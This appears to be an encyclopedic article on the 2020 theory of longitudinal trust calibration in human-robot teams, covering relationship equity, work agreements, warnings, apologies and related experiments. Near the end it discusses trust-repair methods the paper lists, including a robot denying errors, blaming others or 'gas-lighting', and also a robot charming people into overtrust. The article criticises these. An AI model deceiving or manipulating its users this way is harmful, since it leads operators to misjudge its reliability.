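# Mark Neerincx and the theory of longitudinal trust calibration in human-robot teams

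## The 2020 paper, its authors and the problem of trust over time

A human-robot team consists of at least one person and at least one robot, software agent or other AI system that share a common goal. People who trust a robot too much may stop checking its work, while those who trust it too little may leave it idle or redo its work by hand. Trust calibration means matching trust to how trustworthy the robot is. Longitudinal trust calibration is this process over the life of a team, which may be months or years.

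*Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* (de Visser, Peeters and colleagues, 2020) offers a theory of how trust in these teams is calibrated over time. The *International Journal of Social Robotics* published it online in November 2019 and in print the next year. The twenty-page article presents a model, ten propositions for other researchers to test, and a catalogue of things a robot might say or do to raise or lower a teammate's trust. It reports no experiment. It uses "robot" to include software agents and other AI systems, whether or not they have a body.

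The US Air Force Office of Scientific Research and the Dutch Ministry of Defence funded the work, the ministry through an exploratory project named Human-AI Teaming. The first of the seven authors, Ewart de Visser, worked at the US Air Force Academy. The last, Mark Neerincx, is professor of human-centred computing at Delft University of Technology and principal scientist at TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied research. The other five are Marieke Peeters of TNO, Malte Jung of Cornell University, Spencer Kohn and Tyler Shaw of George Mason University, and Richard Pak of Clemson University.

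### Trust, reliance and calibration

De Visser and colleagues use a definition of trust that Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman wrote for organisations in 1995. They defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. Suppose a fire service sends a tracked robot into a collapsed factory to look for survivors, and an operator outside reads its reports. The operator trusts the robot if, when it reports that a stairwell is empty, she is prepared to send her crew elsewhere, even though someone in the stairwell may die if the report is wrong.

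Trustworthiness is a property of the robot. It has three components, also from the 1995 paper: ability, integrity and benevolence. Ability here is how well the robot detects people under rubble. Integrity might mean that it reports a failed heat sensor, and benevolence that its route planning puts the crew's safety ahead of covering the building quickly. Perceived trustworthiness is what the operator believes about these three components, and her beliefs may be wrong.

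Reliance is the act of handing over a task that matters and expecting the other party to do it properly and on time. It can differ from trust. A commander with grave doubts about the robot may still send it in because the building is too hot for people. *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (de Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that showed the reverse. People put moral questions to an AI system, which some met as a web client and others as a humanlike robot. They rated both versions highly trustworthy but had little intention of relying on either.

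The theory also includes the trust stance, which is one teammate's readiness to trust another with a particular task or situation. The operator may have an open stance towards the robot when it maps corridors and a closed one when it listens for voices.

The authors draw calibration as a graph of perceived against actual trustworthiness. Trust is calibrated where the two match, along a diagonal line. In a hypothetical example, a robot finds seven of every ten people in a smoke-filled building. An operator who believes it finds nine is above the line, in overtrust, and will skip second searches that were needed. An operator who believes it finds four is below the line, in undertrust, and will send people into rooms the robot could have covered. Miscalibration is the prediction error, perceived minus actual trustworthiness, which is plus two for the first operator, minus three for the second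 and zero for anyone on the diagonal. In a later version of the graph, de Visser, Momen and colleagues label the consequences, misuse above the line and disuse below it, and add remedies. Trust dampening, such as a warning about the robot's limits, lowers perceived trustworthiness towards the line, while trust repair, such as an apology, raises it.

The graph is useful but rather coarse. A single axis combines ability, integrity and benevolence, and it covers every task, though the robot may be good at one and poor at the next. The graph also plots a belief, whereas trust under the 1995 definition is a willingness. A commander who knows that the robot misses three people in ten but still declares the building clear based on its report is exactly on the diagonal. Her mistake was in weighing the risk, a step that the full model places between belief and trust stance but the graph omits.

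The authors' definition of miscalibration also covers a teammate that misjudges itself. If the robot's software computes high confidence from images taken through a fogged lens, the error starts inside the robot and carries over into its warnings to the operator.

### Why months matter

Points on the graph can move even when the operator's belief stays the same. If engineers improve the robot until it finds nine people in ten, an operator who still believes it finds seven undertrusts it. If smoke damages its camera and it finds fewer than seven, the same belief is overtrust.

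According to de Visser and colleagues, research before 2020 had mostly established how much people trust a robot at the outset and what determines that trust. With few exceptions, they wrote, the field had little understanding of how trust forms, rises and falls from one interaction to the next. Their criticism applied partly to de Visser's own earlier research, since the work they cited on initial trust included a 2011 meta-analysis he had co-written on factors that affect trust in robots. They wanted to study trust as a process that teammates keep correcting while they work out who does which task and how to coordinate.

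Experience alone may not correct misplaced trust. De Visser, Momen and colleagues recall an early study of their own in which trust within teams of people and unmanned vehicles grew with experience, even though the robot made many mistakes. A theory of calibration therefore has to explain when growing familiarity fails to make trust more accurate.

Long studies remain scarce. A review of the field, *Long-term interactions with social robots* (2025), found a strong focus on real-world settings but few studies of workplaces, where most human-robot teams would be. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) followed blind people using a navigation robot through three sessions in three weeks. That is long compared with most evaluations of navigation aids, which last a few hours, but short compared with the months to years in the 2020 definition of longitudinal teaming.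 *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) reports that most experiments on AI that advises people on decisions still take place within a single session.

### From rescue crews to married couples

The idea first appeared in a two-page paper for a conference on human-robot interaction in Vienna in March 2017. De Visser, Pak and Neerincx (2017), in *Trust Development and Repair in Human-Robot Teams*, called on the field to study how trust between people and robots develops and how a robot might repair it after a failure. They wrote that no framework for this existed. As a thought experiment, they considered an urban search-and-rescue team and identified four relationships in which trust could grow or break.

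- Operator and robot: trust becomes more important as robots act more autonomously and one operator handles several of them.
- Commander and operator: the commander has to trust both the person and the machine, and when a search goes badly it may be unclear which of them is to blame.
- Team and team: nobody knew how robots would affect the rapport between groups. The authors suggested human-dog teams as one possible analogy.
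- Victim and robot: the victim is no expert, does not control the robot, and may be hurt and frightened. A victim who trusts it may reveal information that speeds the rescue.

They also noted that trust in one relationship can affect trust in another, as when an operator's conflict with a robot damages the commander's confidence in the operator. The 2020 article keeps much of this and repeats two passages on future research almost word for word, one about a shared vocabulary for people and robots and the other about measuring trust. It replaces the four-party rescue team with a model of two teammates, and covers the wider group mainly in a short discussion of how one member's behaviour spreads to others.

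*From 'automation' to 'autonomy'* (2018), written by de Visser, Pak and Shaw without Neerincx, was a step between the two papers. They proposed that designers build machines able to repair trust and think of a person's connection to an autonomous machine as a relationship between two people, where older practice had treated it as the use of a tool. For anyone who accepts that comparison, research on long human relationships is an obvious place to look for a theory.

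The psychologist John Gottman studied couples by recording their exchanges moment by moment over long periods. His work gave de Visser and colleagues two things that trust research on robots lacked: a way to track a relationship through time, and strategies both for repairing trust that was too low, the subject of the 2017 paper, and for dampening trust that was too high.

The authors grant that trust between a person and a robot may differ from trust between people, and claim only that the human case can yield insights. To support the parallel, they mention findings that people form relationships with machines in similar ways through the hormone oxytocin, but they cite the two-page paper of 2017, which contains nothing about oxytocin. This is presumably a mistake in the reference list. The case for borrowing from Gottman therefore depends on whether the borrowed ideas predict anything about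 robots.

### Neerincx's part in it

The article does not state who wrote which section, but three of its themes clearly appear in Neerincx's earlier work, much of it on rescue robots.

That work was already about long missions. *TRADR Project* describes a disaster-response robotics programme based on the premise that any accident serious enough to need robots would probably need them repeatedly, over hours, days or even months. The system therefore had to keep its maps and its knowledge of the team from one sortie to the next. In March 2018 Neerincx was also one of the eight organisers of a meeting in Chicago. De Greeff, Hayes and colleagues (2018) announced it in *Workshop on Longitudinal Human-Robot Teaming*, arguing that teamwork with robots can hardly happen only in the moment.

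The first theme is the work agreement, an explicit rule between teammates about who must do what, and when. Mioch, Peeters and Neerincx (2018) formally described such rules in *Improving Adaptive Human-Robot Cooperation through Work Agreements* and tested the description on a robot within TRADR, where it produced the adaptive behaviour they wanted. They also wrote that a team should base its division of tasks on "trust stances", two years before the term became part of the longitudinal model.

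The second is explanation. *Using Perceptual and Cognitive Explanations for Enhanced Human-Agent Team Performance* (Neerincx, van der Waa and colleagues, 2018) distinguished explanations of how an AI system processed its data from explanations in terms of its goals and beliefs. The 2020 article's section on explanation uses the same division.

The shared vocabulary, or ontology, is a formal list of the things and relations in a domain, which both people and machines can use. *Ontological Reasoning for Human-Robot Teaming in Search and Rescue Missions* (Bagosi, Hindriks and Neerincx, 2016) presents one for rescue teams in which each member, human or robot, has a software agent that draws on a common store of knowledge. *Ontology Design for Task Allocation and Management in Urban Search and Rescue* (Saad, Hindriks and Neerincx, 2018) presents another, built from terms that firefighters commonly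 use. Firefighters tried it in a task-allocation exercise, and the results supported its use for sharing information and helping the team leader assign tasks. The 2020 article lists an ontology of this kind as work in progress.

It is reasonable to infer that Neerincx and Peeters brought these three themes to the paper. Peeters also co-authored the work-agreement study, so his share can't be separated from hers on the available record. Similarly, the material on emotional exchange in teams is closest to Jung's earlier research, and the material on trust repair is closest to that of de Visser, Pak, Shaw and Kohn. Neerincx has remained interested in the long term. TNO's *Mark Neerincx* page gives his research area as collaboration in which people and AI systems keep learning together for life.

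### The model and its stated limits

The model has four parts. *Relationship equity* is the accumulated goodwill between two teammates, which each act towards the other raises or lowers. The *social collaborative processes* are the joint work and the formal and informal agreements teammates use to organise it. Under *perceptions of the team partner*, each side predicts how trustworthy the other is, weighs the risk, adopts a trust stance and revises it when events contradict the prediction. The authors call this passive calibration. *Perceptions of self* cover active calibration, in which a teammate concludes that the other has misjudged it and intervenes, for example with an explanation or an apology.

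All four parts apply to both sides, so the robot needs a model of the operator just as she needs one of the robot. De Visser and colleagues acknowledge that the machines of 2019 were far from this, and say their theory concerns the future social abilities of robots. In the teams of the time, people made up for robots' social deficiencies, which the authors thought robots would have to overcome for long-term cooperation.

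They also stated that the model was not ready to be programmed. It has boxes and arrows but no equations for how much one failure should lower trust, or how quickly a trust stance should follow new evidence. They expected that existing computational models could supply such formulas, and described their own model as a framework that narrower models of trust would fit into.

The article deliberately prescribes no way to measure trust, and this omission has the largest consequences. Disciplines measure trust very differently, and the authors consider the resulting flexibility a strength. But they also call the model predictive. If one laboratory measures trust with a questionnaire and another by how often people accept a robot's advice, the two can reach opposite conclusions about the same proposition, and the theory provides no way to decide between them. The definition of trust has also changed.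 By 2023, de Visser, Momen and colleagues were defining it as a continuous process of setting and updating a policy towards another agent in risky situations. This makes updating part of trust itself and would call for repeated measurements where a single rating might once have been enough.

The theory also leaves out variables that may matter where the interaction is not social, as when an operator watches a robot that never addresses her. And the claim that better calibration benefits everyone assumes that all teammates are sincere and well-meaning. The authors note that an actor aware of its influence on another's trust can use that influence to hinder calibration as well as to improve it.

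## Relationship equity: how past interactions shape trust

De Visser and colleagues present relationship equity, the goodwill that builds up between two teammates, as the new part of their model. Jokes and courtesies count towards it as well as work. They liken it to social capital and took some inspiration from equity theory in social psychology. In equity theory, a relationship is equitable when both partners get the same return on what they put in, and unequal returns cause distress. In the 2020 model, by contrast, equity is mainly total benefits minus total costs, so a pair could have plenty of it even if one partner does most of the giving.

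Proposition 1 is a design recommendation that a robot teammate should have access to a "relationship equity bank", a record that rises with each positive act and falls with each negative one. It is unclear whose view this record should reflect. For example, a rescue robot's software might log each hourly status message as a courtesy while its operator finds the messages irritating. The recorded balance would then rise even though she was losing goodwill toward the robot.

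### The passive loop

Passive calibration repeats each time the teammates work together. For example, on the second day of the search, the operator of the tracked robot in the collapsed factory predicts how well it will find people, based on what she has seen it do. She then weighs the risk of using it in the east wing, given the rules and habits they already have. The risk is lower if a dog team will search the same rooms an hour later, because a survivor the robot misses is less likely to die.

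From this she forms a trust stance, perhaps open for the offices and closed for the machine hall. Based on that stance, she may add or relax a rule for how they work. They then search, and she compares the robot's reports with what the crews find afterwards. She uses any gap between her prediction and the result to revise her view before the third day.

De Visser and colleagues describe equity as "a lens through which future interactions are perceived and interpreted". Goodwill left over from the first day leads the operator to predict better performance from the robot and take a more open stance toward it. It affects her assessment of risk less directly, through the rules the pair have already agreed on. Its effect is probably largest when she judges the results. If the robot misses a man behind a fallen press, an operator who likes it may blame the noise of the pumps, while one who has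 struggled with it all day may conclude that it is useless. De Visser and colleagues expect a relationship with a lot of positive equity to survive such a failure almost unchanged, and one with negative equity to suffer even from small failures.

They also expect the loop to reduce miscalibration overall, but it can do so only when errors are discovered. If the operator marks a room as clear because the robot reported it clear, and nobody searches it again, a missed survivor produces no prediction error and her overtrust continues. Undertrust can last for a similar reason. As long as she keeps the robot out of the machine hall, she will not see it do well there.

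Proposition 5 is that trust calibration feeds back into relationship equity, with calibrated trust increasing it and miscalibrated trust decreasing it. The decrease is plausible for undertrust, since few people like having a colleague check everything they do, but less plausible for overtrust. An operator who believes that the robot finds nine people in ten, when it finds seven, may be very pleased with it until the failures surface.

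Unusually good performance raises another problem. The authors count it as a trust violation because it departs from what the other side expected, and they write that the bank builds up or breaks down depending on whether trust is violated. If the operator expects four finds in ten and gets nine, the surprise should therefore lower equity. But under Proposition 1 it should raise equity, since finding five more survivors is surely a positive act. The authors would have to amend one of these statements before anyone could program the bank.

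### Work agreements and informal habits

De Visser and colleagues write each work agreement as a relation with four places, ⟨debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent⟩. The debtor owes it to the creditor to bring about the consequent once the antecedent is true. Researchers who study societies of software agents developed this notation, and they usually call the rules social commitments. A rescue team might have these two:

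- ⟨robot, operator, the robot is less than 80% confident that a room is empty, send her the images and wait for a decision⟩
- ⟨operator, robot, the robot has sent images for a decision, answer within two minutes⟩

While the robot is 95% confident, the first agreement doesn't require it to do anything. When its confidence drops to 70%, the robot must send the operator the images and may not mark the room as clear by itself. Sending the images triggers the second agreement, which requires her to answer. The rules limit the damage from a doubtful reading, but they also take time and restrict the robot's autonomy. Other agreements might set how closely teammates check each other's work or when one needs permission to start the next task.

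Proposition 2 is that lower relationship equity will predict more formal work agreements as a way of reducing risk. Proposition 3 is that higher equity will predict more informal collaboration, with fewer rules and corrections and a less controlling atmosphere. The reasoning is that an operator with little goodwill towards the robot will not count on it to act sensibly in a situation nobody discussed, and she will tend to interpret ambiguous behaviour unfavourably. A written rule means she has to guess less and makes a breach easy to identify, whereas a disappointed expectation can be hard even to describe.

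The authors support the benefits of informal contact with a *New York Times Magazine* article about Google's teams and a 2004 chapter on psychological safety in organisations, both about teams of people. The prediction would be difficult to test with robots. A new team has little goodwill and little knowledge of what its members can do, and both usually grow over the months. If the number of rules falls, better knowledge of the robot might fully explain the change. Researchers would need to compare teams that know their robot equally well but like it to different degrees, on tasks with the same risk. They would also have to exclude rules that a fire service imposes on everyone regardless of goodwill.

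Proposition 4 is about how behaviour spreads. De Visser and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which a robot expressed vulnerability and the people in its group began to do the same, which they call a ripple effect. Hostility can also spread, when each side answers one unfriendly act with another. They predict that such tit-for-tat reactions will be positive where relationship equity is higher and negative where it is lower. They add that longer miscalibration can lead to another problem, in which one teammate tries to make up for a failure that the other never noticed. The first becomes frustrated at getting no acknowledgement, which confuses the second, and a small misunderstanding grows.

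### The balance and the area under it

The bank has a precursor in Gottman's research on couples. In a 1992 study, he and Robert Levenson used a point graph, which plots the running total of positive minus negative expressions as a line. De Visser and colleagues call an interaction regulated if the line keeps rising and non-regulated if it falls.

They describe equity as the accumulated balance, which would be the height of the line. But they also write that in practice equity is best understood as the area under the line, an idea they credit partly to a 2017 study of trust in automation. The two quantities differ. Suppose each good act counts as +1 and each bad act as −1, and the area is the sum of the heights after each act. One pair has three good acts followed by three bad ones, and another has three bad acts followed by three good ones.

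| After act | Good first: balance | Good first: area | Bad first: balance | Bad first: area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | +2 | +3 | −2 | −3 |
| 3 | +3 | +6 | −3 | −6 |
| 4 | +2 | +8 | −2 | −8 |
| 5 | +1 | +9 | −1 | −9 |
| 6 | 0 | +9 | 0 | −9 |

Both pairs finish with a balance of 0, but their areas are +9 and −9. The area depends on order because early acts stay in the sum for longer. With six acts, the first counts six times and the last counts once. This seems backwards as a measure of goodwill, at least here, since the pair at +9 has just had three bad exchanges and the pair at −9 three good ones.

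The area also conflicts with Proposition 1, under which equity must fall with every negative act. In the table, the first pair's fourth exchange is bad, yet their area rises from 6 to 8 because the balance is still above zero. The balance satisfies the proposition, so it is the better reading. Neither measure contains the absorbing effect that the authors want from equity. A bad act lowers the balance by one point whether the pair starts at +50 or −50. The claim that goodwill softens a failure is a separate assumption that needs its own evidence.

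### What the evidence supports

The evidence in the 2020 article mostly concerns a third quantity, the ratio of positive to negative behaviour. Findings about this ratio do not necessarily apply to the bank, because one pair can have a lower ratio than another but a higher balance. For example, three good acts and one bad one give a ratio of 3 and a balance of +2, while sixty good acts and forty bad ones give a ratio of 1.5 and a balance of +20.

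De Visser and colleagues rely on Gottman's research on couples, and report that outcomes are good in the short and long term as long as positive behaviour exceeds negative. This may be because kindness keeps couples together, or because couples who would stay together anyway find it easier to be kind. A pattern that separates lasting marriages from failed ones in one sample also needs to be tested on new couples before it counts as a prediction.

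For teams, they cite four papers. Two are in doubt: a 2004 paper by Marcial Losada and Emily Heaphy on business teams, and a 2005 paper by Barbara Fredrickson and Losada on human flourishing. The second became famous for its claim that people flourish if their ratio of positive to negative emotions lies between 2.9013 and 11.6346. Fredrickson and Losada applied the lower threshold to individuals, couples and groups of any size.

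The numbers came from a model that Losada had published in 1999. He had observed sixty business teams, each with eight members, while coders behind one-way mirrors classified what people said in meetings. He then described the teams with the Lorenz equations, a simplified model of how a heated fluid circulates:

dX/dt = σ(Y − X)  
dY/dt = rX − Y − XZ  
dZ/dt = XY − bZ

In the original, X, Y and Z describe the fluid's motion and temperature, and σ, b and r are constants. Losada relabelled the variables as the balance between inquiry and advocacy, the balance between talk about others and about oneself, and "emotional space". He set r to the number of statistical links between team members' behaviour, which averaged 32 in high-performing teams, 22 in medium ones and 18 in low ones.

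Brown, Sokal and Friedman (2013), in *The Complex Dynamics of Wishful Thinking*, found no justification for any of this. Equations of this kind require quantities that change smoothly and depend only on their present values, and Losada had not shown that his data met these conditions. His published curves were computer simulations of the Lorenz equations with new labels. He had set σ to 10 and b to 8/3, values that earlier researchers chose to illustrate the behaviour of fluids. The number of links also depends on team size, so even a valid result would have applied only to teams of eight. The 2004 paper relied on the 1999 model and claimed to connect its r to the ratio of positive to negative remarks, and the 2005 paper derived its thresholds from both.

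Fredrickson and Losada then withdrew the model and its predictions in a 2013 correction in *American Psychologist*. The rest of the 2005 paper stands. In July 2014, Retraction Watch, a site that tracks corrections to the scientific literature, reported that *American Behavioral Scientist* had issued an expression of concern about the model and predictions in the 2004 paper (*"Positivity ratio" research now subject to an expression of concern*). The notice is not a retraction. De Visser and colleagues cited both papers about six years after the correction without mentioning the dispute.

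In *Updated Thinking on Positivity Ratios*, Fredrickson (2013) defended the value of a high ratio on empirical grounds and argued that a threshold remained possible. Brown, Sokal and Friedman (2014) replied in *The Persistence of Wishful Thinking*, re-examining the two student samples from the 2005 paper. In the first sample, the average ratio was 3.2 among flourishing students and 2.3 among the others. In the second, the averages were 3.4 and 2.1, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The critics accept this as some evidence that flourishing and the ratio rise together. But they estimate from the published averages that about 36% of the students who were not flourishing had ratios above 2.9013, which is hard to reconcile with a tipping point at that value.

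Other data show much the same pattern. In a 2012 study of 595 Portuguese retail workers, creativity rose with the ratio, without a jump at any value. Sokal (2015), in *Physics envy in psychology*, concluded that significant evidence supported positive correlations with the ratio, but that the direction of cause and effect was uncertain.

This criticism weakens the theory of longitudinal trust calibration less than one might expect, because the theory contains no threshold or Lorenz equations, and a point graph is just a count. The theory needs only the weaker claim that a surplus of positive acts helps a relationship. Even so, the student data are about emotions that individuals reported over 28 days, which are quite different from what two teammates do to each other.

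Most of the support for teams therefore has to come from the other two papers, both by Jung, one of the seven authors. De Visser and colleagues report that in one study the ratio predicted people's satisfaction with their group and the team's performance. They cite a 2015 paper on robots that moderate team conflict, which they cite again shortly afterwards for showing that a robot can repair negative behaviour. The other is a 2016 paper by Jung alone on predicting team performance from short samples of conflict. Both are closer to the theory than Losada's work because they concern how teammates treat each other. But a link between the ratio and performance would still not show that goodwill towards a robot reduces the effect of its next error.

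### Goodwill can preserve overtrust

If goodwill does lead people to discount a robot's failures, they will discount informative failures as well as unlucky ones. A simple example, which is not in the 2020 article, shows the trade-off. Suppose two operators believe that a robot finds nine people in ten, when it actually finds seven on every mission. After each mission, the first operator corrects half of her remaining error. The second likes the robot, makes excuses for it and corrects only a tenth. After five missions, the first believes it finds about 7.1 people in ten, while the second still believes it finds about 8.2.

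Now suppose that both operators start with the correct belief, seven, and the robot has one unlucky mission on which it finds four. The first operator's estimate falls to 5.5, while the second's falls only to 6.7 because her goodwill keeps her from overreacting. So equity improves calibration when a failure is unrepresentative and worsens it when the failure reveals a real weakness, and an operator often can't tell which kind of failure she is seeing.

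The problem is greater because the bank also counts social acts. A robot could build up a large balance by being polite and amusing, without finding any survivors, and in the model that balance can raise its perceived trustworthiness. The authors assume that teammates are sincere and benevolent, which excludes a robot designed to charm people into relying on it. But an operator who is fond of a sincere robot could still trust it too much if its heat sensor is poor.

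Khan (2026), in *What Are We Measuring?*, argues that research on robots should treat bonding and trust as separate. Trust, in Khan's account, is a judgement about whether the robot will perform reliably, and it can change after a single failure. A bond is an attachment that grows slowly through positive contact. Khan crosses the two to get four states of a relationship:

| | Low trust | High trust |
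|---|---|---|
| **Weak bond** | avoidance | functional |
| **Strong bond** | dependence | symbiosis |

Khan's bond works much like relationship equity. It makes a failure feel less threatening and gives the person a long history to weigh it against. This helps in symbiosis, because the relationship survives occasional mistakes, but it is dangerous in dependence. Khan gives the example of an older person in care who still trusts a robot's reminders although it can no longer give them reliably. A robot designed to maximise engagement would make this worse, because the closeness and calm that come from the bond would look like signs of success.

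The example fits the dependence box poorly. Someone who takes the robot's reminders at face value seems to trust it a great deal, and her mistake is to keep trusting it when it no longer deserves that. Khan's diagram leaves out the robot's actual trustworthiness. The 2020 calibration graph includes it but leaves out attachment. An account of the older person's situation needs both trustworthiness and attachment.

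Khan cites evidence that a bond can outlast a robot's usefulness. In one study, families were given a robot that read with their children. Four years later, 18 of the 19 families still had the robot and described it as a member of the household, though the children had outgrown it. Nobody came to harm by relying on it. Overtrust can also arise with almost no history. In an evacuation experiment that Khan describes, all 26 participants followed a robot during a simulated emergency, although half of them had seen it perform poorly minutes before.

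To Khan's knowledge, no long-term study has recorded signs of bonding, such as lower stress in the robot's presence, together with a validated trust questionnaire. Even such a study would leave cause and effect uncertain. A stronger test would create the goodwill first, for instance by giving one group a week of friendly exchanges with a robot and another group a week of neutral ones. Both groups would get the same information about the robot's abilities and then see the same errors, some caused by bad luck and some by a failing sensor. If equity works as de Visser and colleagues propose, the friendly group should have more accurate beliefs after the bad luck. If goodwill leads to overtrust, that group should also be slower to notice the failing sensor.

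## Predicting trust violations, and repairing or dampening trust

In active calibration, the robot tries to correct the operator's mistaken beliefs about it. In the model of de Visser and colleagues, the robot compares its estimate of its own performance, which they call self-confidence, with its estimate of what the operator believes about it, which they call a theory of mind. If the estimates differ, the robot decides whether to intervene.

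Suppose soot has covered part of the rescue robot's camera. The robot estimates that it will now find five of every ten people, while the operator's orders suggest that she still expects it to find eight. The robot should warn her before she sends it into the machine hall. If she expected it to find only two, it could show her its results from similar rooms. The operator can also correct the robot's expectations of her, for instance by telling it that she is tired and will answer slowly.

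Engineers have already built parts of this loop. De Visser and colleagues describe a 2018 study in which a robot arm inferred how much its human partner trusted it, and moved a critical object only once that trust was high enough. To tell whether the partner trusted it too much, such a robot would also need a good estimate of its own performance.

### The four cases

The paper classifies the robot's forecasts with signal detection theory, which sorts yes-or-no judgements by what the observer predicted and what then happened. The robot predicts whether its next action will violate the operator's trust, that is, depart from what her trust stance led her to expect.

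| Case | Violation expected? | Violation occurs? | What the robot does | Invented example, per 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | yes | yes | lowers expectations beforehand and refers back to the warning afterwards | 8 |
| False alarm | yes | no | lowers expectations unnecessarily | 18 |
| Miss | no | yes | tries to repair trust | 2 |
| Correct rejection | no | no | nothing special, beyond general transparency | 72 |

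In the invented example, 10 of the robot's 100 actions violate the operator's trust. The robot predicts 80% of these and warns her, but it also warns her before 20% of the other 90. Its predictions are right for 80 of the 100 actions, yet 18 of its 26 warnings are unnecessary because violations are rare. If engineers halved the number of violations and these percentages stayed the same, the robot would give 4 useful warnings and 19 unnecessary ones.

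De Visser and colleagues think a false alarm may have some benefit, because it may prompt the operator to guide the robot more closely, but they accept that it could reduce trust over time. They don't quantify the harm of false alarms or surprise failures, or set a threshold for warning. In the example, the robot announces 8 failures that would otherwise have come as surprises, but it also gives 18 unnecessary warnings. This is worthwhile only if a surprise failure does more than 2.25 times (18/8) as much harm as an unnecessary warning. It surely does when people may be lying under rubble, but it may not when the robot is fetching tools.

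More generally, let p be the probability of a violation, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm, and assume that correct forecasts cost nothing. Staying silent has an expected cost of pM, and warning has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. The robot should therefore warn when

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold for warning the operator is 10%. False alarms might become more harmful in a long-lived team, because each one could make the operator more likely to ignore the next warning.

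The definition of a hit also has a problem, because it would count a successful warning as a false alarm. If a warning works, the operator lowers her expectations, so the failure that follows is what she expected and is not a violation under the paper's definition. The intended meaning is presumably a violation of the stance she held before the warning.

Proposition 6 is that hits and correct rejections make miscalibration less likely, while false alarms and misses make it more likely. This may hold on average, but it confuses the robot's forecasting errors with the operator's mistaken beliefs. Suppose she thinks the robot finds nine people in ten when it actually finds seven. An unnecessary warning that lowers her estimate to eight improves her calibration. A miss might do the same by letting her see the robot fail.

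### What the robot can say or show

De Visser and colleagues list fifteen methods of trust repair, five of which are forms of apology. In an apology, the robot admits fault and expresses remorse. It can add a promise to improve, or wait to apologise until it next approaches a situation like the one where it failed. It can also explain the cause of an error without accepting fault. Proposition 7 is that repair will help to increase trust if it is well timed and in proportion to the violation. De Visser and colleagues don't define good timing, so a defender of the proposition could always blame a failed apology on bad timing.

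To dampen trust, a robot can warn that it may perform badly in the current conditions, admit low confidence in its present task, or ask for help. Neerincx and his co-authors think dampening may be needed most with a new machine, because people often expect too much of one. They describe dampening as a reaction to a lucky guess or an unnoticed mistake, but in a hit, when the robot correctly predicts a trust violation, it dampens trust before it acts. In Proposition 8, they predict that adjusting people's expectations before anticipated errors will make trust more resilient.

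Transparency can raise or lower trust. The robot might display its past errors, indicate its confidence with a gauge or facial expression, or show the operator only the critical situations in which it would have to act immediately.

The paper's approach to explanation draws on work from Neerincx's group. An *intuitive confidence measure* gives the likelihood that a single output is correct, based on its similarity to previous cases. The robot might report that it is reasonably certain there is a victim at location A. A *contrastive explanation* compares what the robot did with an alternative the operator has in mind. If she asks why it went through the loading bay instead of the corridor, the robot can mention the risk of an explosion in the corridor and leave out everything the two routes have in common.

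Proposition 9 is that transparency will help to calibrate trust by providing accurate information about the robot, and Proposition 10 is the same prediction for explanation. An experiment in which a robot explains itself will therefore usually provide evidence about both.

### Higher trust is not always better trust

De Visser and colleagues define repair as behaviour "aimed at increasing trustworthiness" and dampening as behaviour aimed at reducing it. They must mean *perceived* trustworthiness, because under a literal reading a robot would repair trust by cleaning its camera and dampen trust by smearing it. An apology leaves the camera as it was and changes only how trustworthy the robot seems. It may also give the operator some evidence of integrity, since a robot that admits its errors is more honest than one that hides them.

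The list of repair methods also includes denial, blaming someone else, and "gas-lighting", in which the robot says that no error occurred. A denial may be true, but if the robot did cause the error, a successful denial makes it seem more trustworthy even though the denial shows that its integrity is poor. The paper assumes that teammates are sincere, which rules out such false denials, but then gas-lighting shouldn't be on a list of methods for calibrating trust.

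Even a sincere apology improves calibration only if the operator has lost too much trust. Suppose again that the robot finds seven out of ten people. If a failure lowers her estimate from nine to seven, she is correct, and an apology that raises it to eight makes her wrong again. If the failure lowers it to five, an apology that raises it to six brings her closer to the truth. Proposition 7 predicts only that trust will increase, so an experiment can support it without showing that calibration improved.

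### Experiments on repair

Esterwood and Robert (2022) divide the usual trust repair strategies into apologies, denials, explanations and promises, and consider each generally effective, though researchers justify them with various theories. Pak, who co-authored the 2020 theory, and Rovira agree with them in *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) that this research lacks a strong theoretical foundation. They object to attributing inconsistent results only to outside factors, such as the timing of the repair or the severity of the violation, because people's experience, ability and motivation may also matter. Timing and severity are the only conditions in Proposition 7.

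Most experiments include a single error. In *Three Strikes and you are out!* (2023), Esterwood and Robert studied repeated errors. Wadley reports in *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes* that 240 participants worked with a robot that made mistakes and followed them with one of the four strategies. After three mistakes, no strategy fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness.

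This suggests a limit to Proposition 7, but full recovery of trust may be the wrong goal, because a robot that has failed three times may well be less reliable than people first thought. Esterwood recommended that robots make sure they have mastered a task before trying to repair trust, which would tie repair to actual performance.

Esther Kox of TNO studied what a robot's apology should contain. In one experiment (Kox, 2025, *Maintaining Human-AI Trust*), 66 people, mostly students, crossed virtual enemy territory with a robot that advised them when to take shelter. Its second piece of advice was wrong, and they ran into an armed enemy. The robot always admitted its mistake. Depending on the group, it then added an explanation, an expression of regret, both or neither.

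On a seven-point scale, average trust fell from 5.06 to 4.01 and then rose to 4.44. The rise was clear among people who heard both regret and an explanation, borderline among those who heard regret alone, and not significant in the other two groups.

There are two reasons to be cautious about taking this as support for Proposition 7. The group that heard both regret and an explanation already trusted the robot less after the error than the groups that heard only one, before the robot had told the groups different things, so its trust had more room to recover. Neither regret nor explanation significantly affected how willing people were to follow the robot's next advice.

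Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, looked at what a robot's explanation reveals. Forty-four students each completed two virtual missions with a partner who guided them around explosives. Half had a human soldier as their partner and half a four-legged robot. On each mission an explosive went off just ahead of them. On one mission the partner then said that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive. On the other, it said that it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. Students rated their partner on a scale from 1 to 5:

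| Explanation | Quality rated | Before explosion | After explosion | After explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
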